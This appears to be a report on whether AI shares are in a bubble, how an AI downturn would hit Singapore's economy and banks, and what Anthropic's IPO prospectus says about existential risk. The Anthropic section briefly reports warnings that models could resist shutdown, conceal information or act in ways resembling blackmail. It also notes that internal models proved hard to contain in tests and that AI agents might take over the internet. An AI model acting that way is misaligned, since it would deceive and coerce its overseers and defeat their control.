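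By October 2025 Dalio's bubble indicator was high, but he said that only tighter money pops a bubble and that easier money was more likely. He expected something like 1998–99, when a bubble grew before it burst, according to investingLive's *Dalio warns of swelling market bubble and ‘ticking time bomb’ U.S. deficit*. In an interview the next month, quoted in Stocktwits' *Ray Dalio Reportedly Says We’re 80% Into A Full-Blown ‘AI Bubble’*, he put the indicator at about 80 per cent of its level in 1929 and 2000. Fortune (2025) reported that he saw no need to panic yet, and eleven months later the S&P 500 was at a record.

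Dalio's warnings then became more urgent. In January 2026 he said AI was in "the early stages of a bubble", according to Fortune (2026). On 3 June he said the market was "close to—not at" the levels of 1929 and 2000. On 22 September, Pringle reported Dalio's forecast that AI would greatly raise productivity but also be a bubble with "devastating effects on many people". The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 reached new records two weeks later, so anyone who sold in June because of his warning had missed further gains by the time he spoke in Singapore.

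AI shares fell sharply in November, but investors were reacting to the American midterm elections and the prospect of a halt to data centre building, not to the mechanism Dalio had described. He could claim some credit for the timing, since he had told Bloomberg in June that debt and conflict over taxes would make the period between the midterms and the 2028 presidential election especially dangerous, but that forecast covered a broad two-year period.

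"Close" is also hard to prove wrong, because he didn't say when prices would fall or by how much. By his own account in *Principles* (2017), he nearly lost his firm in 1982 after predicting a depression that never came, and that may have taught him to avoid precise forecasts. His warning can still be tested. If he is right, shares in AI companies with a lot of debt should fall more than shares in rich ones when bond yields rise, and investors who borrowed to buy shares should do much of the selling.

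### The case against a bubble

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson argues against a bubble partly on the basis of demand. According to BNN Bloomberg, he says the labs' models are already good enough to drive real economic activity, which expands as people use them more. He also calls shares such as Nvidia's cheap by their own past standards, meaning that their multiples (the share price divided by yearly profit per share) are low. Prices run far ahead of profits in a typical bubble, but here profits have grown so fast that prices have barely kept up.

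Conrad DeQuadros of Citi Wealth adds that past investment booms squeezed companies' profit margins, whereas American margins today are near all-time highs. Investors have also been selective. In the last week of July, Microsoft's shares rose 18 per cent and Amazon's 10 per cent, while Alphabet's fell 4 per cent and Meta's nearly 10 per cent, although all four companies had reported strong earnings. Lichtenberg reads this as a sign that a reckoning is near, but it also shows that investors are reading the accounts and judging each company's spending separately, which buyers in a mania mostly don't do.

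The best reply to Luria comes from analysts who agree with him about the multiples. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs said in August that there did not seem to be a valuation bubble in technology but that there might be an earnings bubble, and Peter Berezin of BCA Research had argued the same for months. A share that costs $100 and earns $5 has a multiple of 20, which looks cheap if the usual figure is 30. But if the boom has doubled the company's profit, the share would earn $2.50 in normal times, and its true multiple is 40.

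Accounting rules help inflate profits during a boom. When a chip maker sells $10 billion of chips that cost $3 billion to make, it reports the $7 billion profit at once. The buyer spreads its $10 billion cost over the life of the chips, perhaps $2 billion a year for five years. In the first year, the two companies' combined profit rises by $5 billion before anyone has paid to use the chips. High margins are therefore weaker evidence of health than they look. DeQuadros could reply that the telecoms companies of the 1990s used similar accounting, and margins still fell.

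Luria is more convincing on Microsoft than on Nvidia, because Microsoft earns a great deal from office software and other products that people would buy without an AI boom, while Nvidia's profits come largely from other companies' capital spending. Real demand is good evidence that AI is useful. Whether that demand justifies the amount of building depends on revenue over the next few years, so a low multiple of this year's profits can't establish that it does.

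### What happened to railway investors

Dalio told the Forbes audience that a good technology is not necessarily a good investment. Customers benefit if the technology is useful, but investors also need to have bought at a low enough price and to keep some of the profit despite competition.

At the Milken summit the same day, Balakrishnan called the present the beginning of another gilded age and said that railroads had been great investments as well as a source of great volatility. "In the long run, it is still great," he said of today's technologies, according to Devaraj.

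Railways were great for passengers in Britain, but railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, even as the network more than doubled in length. Companies had built competing lines, and many shareholders had paid only a deposit and had to pay the rest when the company asked for it. Some sold other shares to raise the money, much as Dalio describes.

In the United States, debt caused more of the damage. The bank Jay Cooke & Company had put its money and reputation behind the Northern Pacific Railway but could not sell enough of the railway's bonds. The bank failed in September 1873 and set off a panic. The railway went bankrupt two years later but completed its line to the Pacific in 1883.

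The BIS groups the British railway mania with the canals of the 1830s, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom boom. Each began with a real breakthrough, attracted more money than the returns could justify, and ended in a recession. The Nasdaq index rose 86 per cent in 1999 and by October 2002 had fallen 77 per cent from its peak. An investor who had bought at the peak then needed a gain of about 335 per cent to break even. That took until 2015, even though the internet had by then changed the world roughly as its promoters had promised.

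Balakrishnan's long run is therefore a reasonable horizon for a country, but it may be too long for someone who retires in five years. The first investors in AI could also do worse than the first investors in railways, because track lasts for decades and the next owner of a bankrupt line could still run trains on it. The next owner of a bankrupt data centre would get a useful building and power connection, but the chips would be losing value every month.

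The next owner of a struggling company often does well. Dalio said in August that a friend who runs an AI company was raising hundreds of millions of dollars because the friend expected a downturn and planned to buy struggling competitors when it came.

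## Singapore's own exposure to an AI downturn

Lawrence Wong told the Forbes conference on 8 October that no boom is forever. He had more reason than most heads of government to worry about an AI downturn, because Singapore makes chips and chip-making equipment, and technology industries have produced most of its recent growth. A sharp cut in data centre spending could easily halve that growth within a year. The central bank's tests suggest that the banks and most listed companies would withstand such a cut, but the tests are weaker evidence about how factories and jobs would fare.

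Wong advised using the boom to build new capabilities and create better jobs before a correction comes. According to Devaraj, he said the economy had grown by 5 per cent for three years in a row. He credited this partly to chip makers with plants in Singapore, such as GlobalFoundries and Micron, and partly to the wider semiconductor industry the country had built around them.

### How a cut in AI spending would reach Singapore

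Singapore's exports and imports together exceed 300 per cent of its GDP (Subhani, 2026, *MAS keeps Singdollar appreciation rate unchanged but warns of elevated inflation*). Trade can be larger than GDP because trade figures count the full price of everything that crosses the border, while GDP counts only the value added within the country. If a company imports $80 of materials and exports $100 of chips, trade rises by $180 and GDP by about $20. A 10 per cent fall in trade therefore wouldn't reduce GDP by 30 per cent, but few economies are so directly affected by changes in foreign orders.

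Demand for AI now drives many of those orders. Chia Der Jiun heads the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. In his July *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), he said that AI-driven electronics had accounted for more than 70 per cent of Asia's export growth so far that year, up from 46 per cent in 2024. He put Singapore's own growth in the first half of 2026 at 6 per cent. MAS expected the technology sector to drive most of the year's growth, according to CNA's *Singapore economy to stay firm for rest of 2026* (2026).

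An economy that depends on one fast-growing sector can slow sharply even if that sector doesn't shrink. In a hypothetical economy where technology industries make up 15 per cent of output and grow 25 per cent in a year, while everything else grows 2.5 per cent, total growth is almost 6 per cent. If the technology industries stop growing, total growth falls to about 2 per cent, and if they shrink by a tenth, it falls to about 0.6 per cent. Singapore's economy slowed even more than this when the dotcom boom ended and demand for electronics collapsed. It grew about 9 per cent in 2000 and shrank about 1 per cent in 2001.

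Part of the effect would come through Taiwan, one of Singapore's largest trading partners. Taiwanese factories make most of the leading AI processors, and each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside it. Micron is expanding its work on this memory in Singapore. If Nvidia, an American company, ordered fewer processors from Taiwan, factories there would need less memory and equipment from abroad, and Singapore's trade with Taiwan would fall.

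New factories also count as business investment, so a downturn would hurt Singapore even before they were finished. Xinhua's *Singapore's 2027 GDP growth seen moderating as AI boom normalizes* (2026) names two that economists expect to support growth in 2027: Micron's memory plant and a chip factory owned by VSMC, a Taiwanese-Dutch joint venture. If the owners postponed their expansion, Singapore would lose construction and installation work first and exports later.

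The effect on jobs is harder to estimate. Chip factories employ few people for the value they produce, so a fall in their output might reduce employment by a smaller percentage than GDP. But Wong said the boom had also helped logistics and professional services. Firms that benefited indirectly could also be hurt by a downturn.

The state would lose investment income too. MAS made investment gains of S$39.8 billion in the year to March 2026, more than twice its ten-year average of S$18.3 billion. Chia said AI-connected companies made up about 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, so a broad portfolio of American shares is now heavily exposed to AI. A single bad year would have little effect on the government's budget, because the constitution lets the government spend up to half of the long-term returns it expects on its reserves, regardless of what they earned the year before. But a lasting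 fall in expected returns would reduce what it could spend, perhaps just as tax revenue from exporters was falling.

The November sell-off shows that a fall in AI shares need not cause all this. AsiaOne's *Singapore upgrades GDP forecast to around 6% for 2026* (2026) reported that on 24 November, less than three weeks after the worst day, the government raised its growth forecast for 2026 from a range of 4.5 to 5.5 per cent to around 6 per cent. Most of the year was already over, so the forecasts for 2027 are better evidence. The bank UOB raised its forecast from 3.2 to 3.8 per cent, and Maybank raised its from 3.3 to 4.2 per cent. Singapore's factories depend on how many chips companies order, and companies plan their data centres many months ahead. Lower share prices hurt the factories only if they last long enough, or make finance scarce enough, to change those plans.

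Both banks expect the big cloud companies' spending to grow more slowly in the second half of 2027. The government forecasts that economic growth will slow to a comfortable 2.5 to 4.5 per cent that year. The forecast assumes that AI spending will keep rising.

### What MAS tested in September

MAS also examined what would happen if AI spending fell, and published the results in its annual *Financial Stability Review* on 22 September, two weeks before the conferences. The review includes stress tests, which are calculations of how firms, households or banks would fare in a bad scenario. In the scenario for companies, investors decide that AI assets are worth less than they had thought, AI investment drops sharply, and firms along the supply chain lose revenue.

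*One-third of Singapore-listed firms at risk in severe AI downturn* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS applied revenue losses of up to 30 per cent and interest rate rises of up to four percentage points to companies listed on the Singapore Exchange. MAS set larger shocks for companies that depended more on the AI supply chain, so a chip supplier would face a harsher test than a supermarket. About 32 per cent of the companies were "at risk" under these shocks.

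A company counted as at risk if it met either of two conditions:

- Its interest coverage ratio was below one. This ratio is usually a company's operating profit divided by the interest it owes, so below one it can't pay the interest out of profit.
- It was losing cash, and its reserves would cover less than six months of the shortfall. A company that loses $1 million a month is at risk with $5 million in the bank, but not with $7 million.

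Higher interest rates and lower revenue do more damage together than either does alone. Take a company with $100 million in revenue, $88 million in costs and $125 million of debt at 4 per cent. It loses 30 per cent of its revenue but can cut its costs by only 25 per cent, because it still has to pay the rent and its core staff. If the interest rate on all its debt also rises to 8 per cent, the coverage ratio changes like this:

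| Situation | Operating profit | Interest | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | $12 million | $5 million | 2.4 |
| Higher rates only | $12 million | $10 million | 1.2 |
| Lower revenue only | $4 million | $5 million | 0.8 |
| Both | $4 million | $10 million | 0.4 |

An AI downturn could coincide with higher rates, even though central banks usually cut rates when growth weakens. Lenders charge risky companies more in a crisis, and an energy shock could keep inflation too high for central banks to cut. The war in the Middle East gave MAS reason to plan for such a shock.

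### One-third at risk, and most able to cope

MAS also concluded that most firms could withstand the shock, thanks to their earnings and cash, and that corporate balance sheets were "generally sound". This is consistent with the headline figure of 32 per cent of the companies being at risk.

The at-risk companies also tend to be small borrowers. They account for about 16 per cent of corporate debt, and their average debt is about two-fifths of the average for other companies. Small firms were over-represented because they have thinner profit margins and less cash. Defaults would matter a great deal to these firms' owners and staff, but less to the banks. If companies defaulted on a quarter of the at-risk debt and lenders recovered 40 per cent of the defaulted amount, the loss would be 2.4 per cent of all corporate debt.

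A company with a ratio below one is at risk but won't necessarily go bankrupt, since it may have years of savings or a rich parent company that will lend to it. Some of the 32 per cent would have been at risk even without an AI downturn. Tan describes an increase in at-risk firms, mainly among those with heavy debts, expensive plant or a reliance on loans to cover day-to-day costs. That increase is a better measure of the harm from a downturn than the total, so the headline is somewhat more alarming than the finding.

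MAS warned that a sharp AI pullback could reduce household incomes and employment. Most borrowers stayed resilient in a severe test, though a small share could run short of cash, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's central bank flags AI investment pullback as key financial stability risk* (2026). The previous year's test, which gives an idea of what MAS considers severe, combined a 20 per cent cut in household income with a rise of one percentage point in mortgage rates, as The Star's *Calls for Singapore households to stay prudent* (2025) reported. Under those conditions, a family earning S$10,000 a month and owing S$600,000 would have S$2,000 less coming in and up to S$500 more to pay each month.

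The scenario for banks combined a downturn in AI-led global growth with tensions in the Middle East. Banks had enough capital to survive it. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors do. MAS expected some loans to go bad but thought the problem would stay under control.

Insurers also had enough capital, and investment funds had enough assets they could sell quickly, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore's households, firms and banks financially resilient to shocks, but vigilance needed* (2026). MAS had warned in 2025 that a sudden change in market prices could cause spikes in withdrawals from funds and losses at insurers, according to The Star's *Singapore banks can weather severe shocks with strong capital buffers* (2025).

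### What the tests leave out

The largest omission from the test of companies is chip makers, because it covered only companies listed in Singapore and neither of the chip makers that Wong named is among them. Shares in Micron and GlobalFoundries trade in New York, and VSMC belongs to its two parent companies. If Micron closed a production line in Singapore, the test would pick up the effect only through local suppliers. The test also leaves out thousands of small private firms.

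Some of the strength that MAS measured comes from the AI boom. Exporters have healthy earnings and cash because AI orders have been strong, and households can repay their loans because employers have been hiring. MAS recognised this problem for whole countries. CNA's *MAS warns of fresh global shocks and AI pullback* (2026) summarised its view that economies that gain from AI exports can bear higher debt costs for now but are also the most vulnerable if the boom cools. Borrowers would have thinner buffers if a downturn came after a year of weak orders.

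Losses can also reinforce one another in ways that are hard to model. A supplier that loses orders lays off engineers, who stop eating out and fall behind on their mortgages. Restaurants then lose money, and banks with more bad loans become reluctant to lend even to sound businesses. Regulators can build some of these effects into a test, but they must guess how frightened people will behave. A test that cuts every household's income by 20 per cent is also gentler in one respect than a real recession, in which most people keep their pay and some lose all of it.

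A stress test can show that banks would survive a particular event, but not how likely that event is or whether the real one will be worse. Eight days after the review, Wong told government economists not to rely too much on forecasting models, according to AsiaOne's *'Economics is not a crystal ball'* (2026). He wasn't speaking about the stress tests, but the advice also applies to them. They are good evidence that Singapore's banks are not fragile, but poor evidence about how deep a recession would be.

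### Danger from a long boom as well

In his July remarks, Chia called the sustainability of the AI boom a major uncertainty and said that both a long boom and a sharp pullback would have significant consequences. In a pullback, the more familiar danger, businesses would invest less, demand for chips would fall, and people whose shares had lost value would spend less. Lenders could also find they had financed companies with no workable business.

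A long boom risks inflation. If AI companies and their suppliers keep bidding for engineers, electricity and building workers, everyone else has to pay more for them. AI might offset this by making workers more productive, but the spending comes first and nobody knows how large the gains will be. A long boom could also make the eventual pullback worse, because companies would have borrowed more and Singapore would have built more factories that depend on AI.

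Chia thought AI investment looked secure in the near term because companies had already committed to orders and the big cloud companies had strong cash flows. He was less sure of the medium term. Like the BIS, he noted that planned spending had outgrown cash flow, and he listed risks to revenue, including expensive energy, uncertain regulation and competition from cheaper models that anyone can download.

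He spoke a day after MAS tightened monetary policy for the second meeting in a row, as South China Morning Post's *Singapore growth to hold firm but AI boom a ‘major uncertainty’* (2026) noted. Most central banks set an interest rate, but MAS manages the exchange rate because it has more influence on inflation in Singapore, where almost 40 cents of every dollar people spend goes on imports. MAS manages the Singapore dollar against a basket of its trading partners' currencies and lets it move within a band. It can tighten policy by making the band rise faster.

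In mid-October a US dollar cost S$1.28 and a barrel of oil about US$106, or S$136. If the Singapore dollar were 5 per cent stronger, the same barrel would cost about S$129. But an exporter that sold US$106 of chips would also receive S$129 instead of S$136, and would still have to pay its staff in Singapore dollars.

MAS left the band's slope, width and centre unchanged on 14 October, a week after the conference warnings, so the Singapore dollar would keep rising at the same pace. Ten of the eleven economists polled by The Wall Street Journal had expected another tightening, according to Morningstar's *Singapore Central Bank Unexpectedly Holds Policy Steady as Growth Slows* (2026). Core inflation, which leaves out housing and private transport, had risen to 2.1 per cent in July and August. Economic growth had slowed from 6.2 per cent in the second quarter to 5.4 per cent in the third.

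MAS named the same two dangers as Chia. A sharper AI pullback could hurt growth, and a boom that spread more widely through the economy could keep inflation high. MAS didn't think a pullback was close. It said strong orders and new production capacity should sustain the technology industries for now (Low, 2026, *Singapore growth to stay firm, but AI boost to moderate in 2027*). Investors sold AI shares heavily three weeks later, but MAS was judging the economy, not share prices, and the November growth forecasts suggest it was right.

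### What a small exporter can do

If AI orders collapsed, MAS could let the Singapore dollar rise more slowly or stop rising. That would help hotels and other businesses whose foreign customers care about price. It would also help chip makers' profits, but it wouldn't bring back many orders, because a company that has cancelled a data centre doesn't need memory chips, even at a lower price. A weaker currency would also make oil and food more expensive. In the scenario MAS set for the banks, where an AI downturn coincides with tensions in the Middle East, MAS might have to choose between supporting exporters and restraining inflation.

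Government spending is probably the better tool. Singapore has large reserves, and in 2009 it drew on them to subsidise wages so that firms would keep their staff through the financial crisis. Wage subsidies work well when demand returns in a year or two. If the downturn came because companies had built too many data centres, orders could stay low for longer, and the subsidies would keep people in jobs that would not last.

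Wong's policy on workers is designed for that second case. He wants to protect every worker, but not every job. Unions administer the government grants that help companies modernise, and companies that take the money are expected to retrain their staff. They may still lay people off, but he asks them to do so only as a last resort, to give notice and compensation, and to tell the union early so it can help people find other work. The system is sensible for gradual change, but a sudden fall in chip orders would test it much harder, because the companies that might hire retrained workers would be cutting back too.

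Wong hopes to build more trade with Latin America and Africa, in line with the usual advice to small exporters to diversify. New markets help when one country imposes a tariff or quarrels with Singapore, but they offer less protection against an AI downturn if they buy electronics for the same boom or if their own economies suffer. The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* (2026) reported the IMF's October warning that an AI correction could have global consequences. Selling different products would help more, because a factory that can switch to chips for cars is safer than one whose product goes almost entirely into AI servers.

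Turning AI factories away would be a poor way to reduce the risk, because Singapore would certainly lose the growth to avoid a loss that may not come. Leow (2026) argues in *Bubble or nothing?* that the country should instead plan for the ups and downs, even if MAS is right that no bubble is about to burst. That means treating part of today's revenue as temporary and not committing it to spending that would be hard to cut later.

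The same reasoning applies to the reserves. A country that already earns much of its income from AI has a reason to own fewer AI shares than other investors do, because its exports and its portfolio could fall at the same time. Temasek's plan to raise AI to as much as 15 per cent of its portfolio may still pay off, but it would add to the exposure to AI that Singapore already has through its factories.

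## Anthropic's warning to investors and the price of existential risk

Anthropic raised a record sum from investors in November 2026 after warning them that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Their decision to invest is weak evidence that they disbelieved the warning, because someone who expects extinction has no safer investment to buy. Safety fears can move share prices through delays, new rules and lawsuits. Fear of extinction itself should affect interest rates more than share prices, though so far there is little evidence that it does.

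### The warning and the sale

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent American regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus that day. A prospectus describes a company to buyers of its shares. Reuters saw a version in September. According to its report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that models could "resist shutdown", conceal information and behave in ways "resembling blackmail". The warning was still in an unpublished draft when the Singapore conferences opened. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October.

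Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above its target range of $70 to $78, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reported that the company raised $79.4 billion and that stock sales by some existing shareholders brought the total to $81.3 billion. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June.

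Trading since then has been volatile. The first-day prices below come from Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), the next two from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the last from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

| Date | Price | Compared with the offer price |
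|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, high during the day | $123.18 | +48% |

American share indices were at seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, so a rising market doesn't explain the first-day gain. Anthropic is about to join the Nasdaq 100, according to the German market report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), and funds that copy that index will have to buy the shares whatever their managers think of AI or the prospectus.

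### Why lawyers list remote dangers

American rules require a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks of buying them, which lawyers call risk factors. If the company leaves out something important and the shares fall, buyers can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed the disclosure document and the banks that handled the sale.

Courts weigh an uncertain event's likelihood and size to decide whether it was important enough to mention. A one in 1,000 chance of wiping out a company worth $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $1.5 billion. A lawyer can write a paragraph about that risk in a few hours, so the company includes one.

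Anthropic also had a more particular reason to mention extinction in its prospectus. In early September one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, according to The State of AI. If Anthropic had then left extinction out of the prospectus, any lawyer suing it later could have quoted that sentence. Journalists quickly saw the problem, and by 10 September Semafor was guessing at the prospectus's wording in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

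The legal protection is useful only if courts and shareholders survive the disaster, as they would after a cyberattack that shut down hospitals but not after human extinction. The lawyers would therefore have wanted the word "catastrophic" even if nobody at the company had believed the risks were "existential".

### What the wording shows about Anthropic's beliefs

Anthropic's risk section fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used when it listed. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose products nobody considers an existential risk, used 50,400. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff or paying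 for too much computing capacity.

The key word in the warning is "could", which can honestly describe a danger of one in a million or one in four. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has elsewhere put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points to a more revealing phrase. Anthropic acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization", which a company copying a standard warning would not have needed to add.

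Mills called these the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic played the danger down. He found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated the control of its models as an ordinary engineering problem. Both are right, because the language is extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's own researchers say in public.

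Cynics suspect that Anthropic's warnings are advertising, since they imply that its product is powerful enough to end the world. Talk of extinction has helped the company stand out from its rivals for years. Such talk is harder to dismiss in a document that directors sign and can be sued over, but the law punishes companies much more for omitting risks than for overstating them, so including the warning carries little legal risk.

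The company's sacrifices for safety are better evidence of its concern than its warning is, but that evidence is mixed. Anthropic said in September that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. It gave no figure for safety spending in the prospectus and called the returns on that spending unclear. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as part of staying at the frontier.

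However, Anthropic's unusual structure makes it hard for new shareholders to force the company to put profit first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, and the founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters. Anthropic's leaders can therefore sacrifice money for safety, though the structure doesn't show that they will.

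### The September call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September, the heads of four rival labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. New York time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a lab, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, agreed that evening, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The four signed no joint letter, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis were replying to Amodei on social media.

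Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. His proposals, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) set out, ran from the easy to the nearly impossible:

- Each lab would give independent evaluators the access of an employee, with an office, a badge and a company laptop. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.
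- The leading labs would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from the American and other democratic governments.
- Countries, including authoritarian ones, would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Harder agreements would cover testing before release and, hardest of all, a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

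He also said American labs should not lose more time to the slowdown than their lead over Chinese labs, or the Chinese projects would overtake them.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was a bid to write rules that suited them. That was a fair test, and Anthropic didn't obviously pass it, because it released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Altman did make a concession, saying OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

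Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), they alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was an unlawful deal between competitors. If rivals agree to hold back a better product, customers get less for their money, much as they do when rivals agree to raise prices. The difficulty for the subscribers is that the four leaders may have praised the essay without agreeing to do anything.

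Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks. Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the competition lawyers and economists whose answers the US Chamber of Commerce published in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. As long as the law is unclear, a cautious company lawyer will advise against meetings at which labs might agree to slow down.

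On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, 2026). Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

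### From a safety concern to a share price

Rohit Sipahimalani of Temasek had named safety fears and regulation among the things that could end the AI rally. Anthropic warned of similar risks in its prospectus, saying that AI capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures and that this could lead to incidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation.

The simplest case is a delay. OpenAI has already shelved a new model after internal safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Straits Times also covered. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. If a new model would have added 20 per cent to that and safety tests delayed it by three months, the company would lose about $3.4 billion in sales. That is 0.2 per cent of its $1.5 trillion valuation, which is small enough for shareholders to ignore.

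A long delay would be more serious because Anthropic has committed to spending $750 billion on computing, according to Mills. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and Anthropic warned that missing certain obligations could put it in default on others.

New rules can do more damage than a delay because they last. The share price formula from Ray Dalio's warning divides next year's payout by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. If the discount rate is 9 per cent and a law permanently cuts growth from 6 to 5.5 per cent, the gap widens from 3 to 3.5 percentage points and the price falls 14 per cent. The same law might help a lab that is already ahead by keeping out new rivals, which Sacks suspected the labs of wanting. It would almost certainly hurt the companies that sell chips to the labs.

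Anthropic also warned that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity to pay. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so if an accident did $10 trillion of damage, the owners of a $1.5 trillion company would bear at most 15 per cent of it. Everybody else would bear the rest, and as Direct Message News pointed out, nobody can opt out of that risk. Even a share price that fully reflected the danger to shareholders would therefore leave out most of the danger to the public.

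Lost trust is the hardest to quantify. A rival's accident can hurt a lab if customers and governments stop trusting the whole industry. A lab can also lose business by being careful. After Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts, even if the company wins in court.

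Axios's report of staff doubts should have lowered Anthropic's share price through all these routes. The shares did hit their low that week, but AiSeek links the fall to a wider retreat from technology stocks, and nine days after the report they were at a record high. Investors may have disbelieved the report, or thought that a company with models too strong to release must have a bright future. Two weeks of one company's share price is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

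### Why a bet on extinction pays nobody

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed to the unusual difficulty of weighing Anthropic's promise against its peril. Part of the difficulty is that investors can't hedge against extinction. Investors who fear a flood can buy shares in a company that makes pumps. But a contract that pays $1 million if AI kills everyone is worth nothing to the buyer, who won't be alive to collect, and the seller can promise any sum because it will never have to pay.

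The same is true of selling AI shares. An investor might move her money from Anthropic into a supermarket chain because she expects AI to wipe out humanity in 2035. If she is right, both investments will be worthless then, as will government bonds, gold and cash, so her fear is no reason to prefer the supermarket.

It does give her a reason to save less. Money she puts away for 2040 is useless to her if she dies in 2035, so she might as well take the holiday now. If enough people reasoned like this, they would save less and borrow more, and lenders could charge higher interest.

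She could try to make money from that by betting that interest rates will rise. If other investors then become frightened too, the bet pays off while everyone is still alive. But she has to guess when, and she may pay for the bet for years while they stay calm.

### Extinction risk in the interest rate

Economists have a standard formula for the interest rate at which people are content to save:

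r ≈ ρ + h + θg

- r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after subtracting inflation.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much less people care about next year simply because it is later.
- h is the chance of extinction in a given year.
- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.
- θ (theta) is how fast an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, someone who is 2 per cent richer values an extra dollar about 2 per cent less.

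The formula comes from asking when a saver is indifferent between a dollar now and 1 + r dollars in a year. The later money has to make up for her impatience, for the chance that she won't be alive to spend it, and for the fact that she will probably be richer by then and need it less. Written out exactly, the condition is

(1 + r) × (1 − h) = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ

and for small numbers this is close to the simple sum.

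| Case | ρ | h | θ | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 1 | 2% | 3% |
| Ordinary growth, extinction risk of 1% a year | 1% | 1% | 1 | 2% | 4% |
| Slightly faster growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 1 | 3% | 4% |
| Explosive growth, no extinction risk | 1% | 0% | 1 | 10% | 11% |

A yearly risk of 1 per cent comes to a little under 10 per cent over a decade, which is close to Hubinger's estimate. If every saver agreed with him, real interest rates would be about one percentage point higher. If they all believed there was a one in four chance of extinction within ten years, rates would be about 2.8 points higher.

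AI shares would fall in that case, because a higher discount rate lowers the value of distant profits. Shares in a water company would fall just as far if its profits were expected to grow as fast.

The table also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the interest rate can be the same whether people fear for their lives or expect to get rich, as in the second and third cases.

### What researchers have found in bond markets

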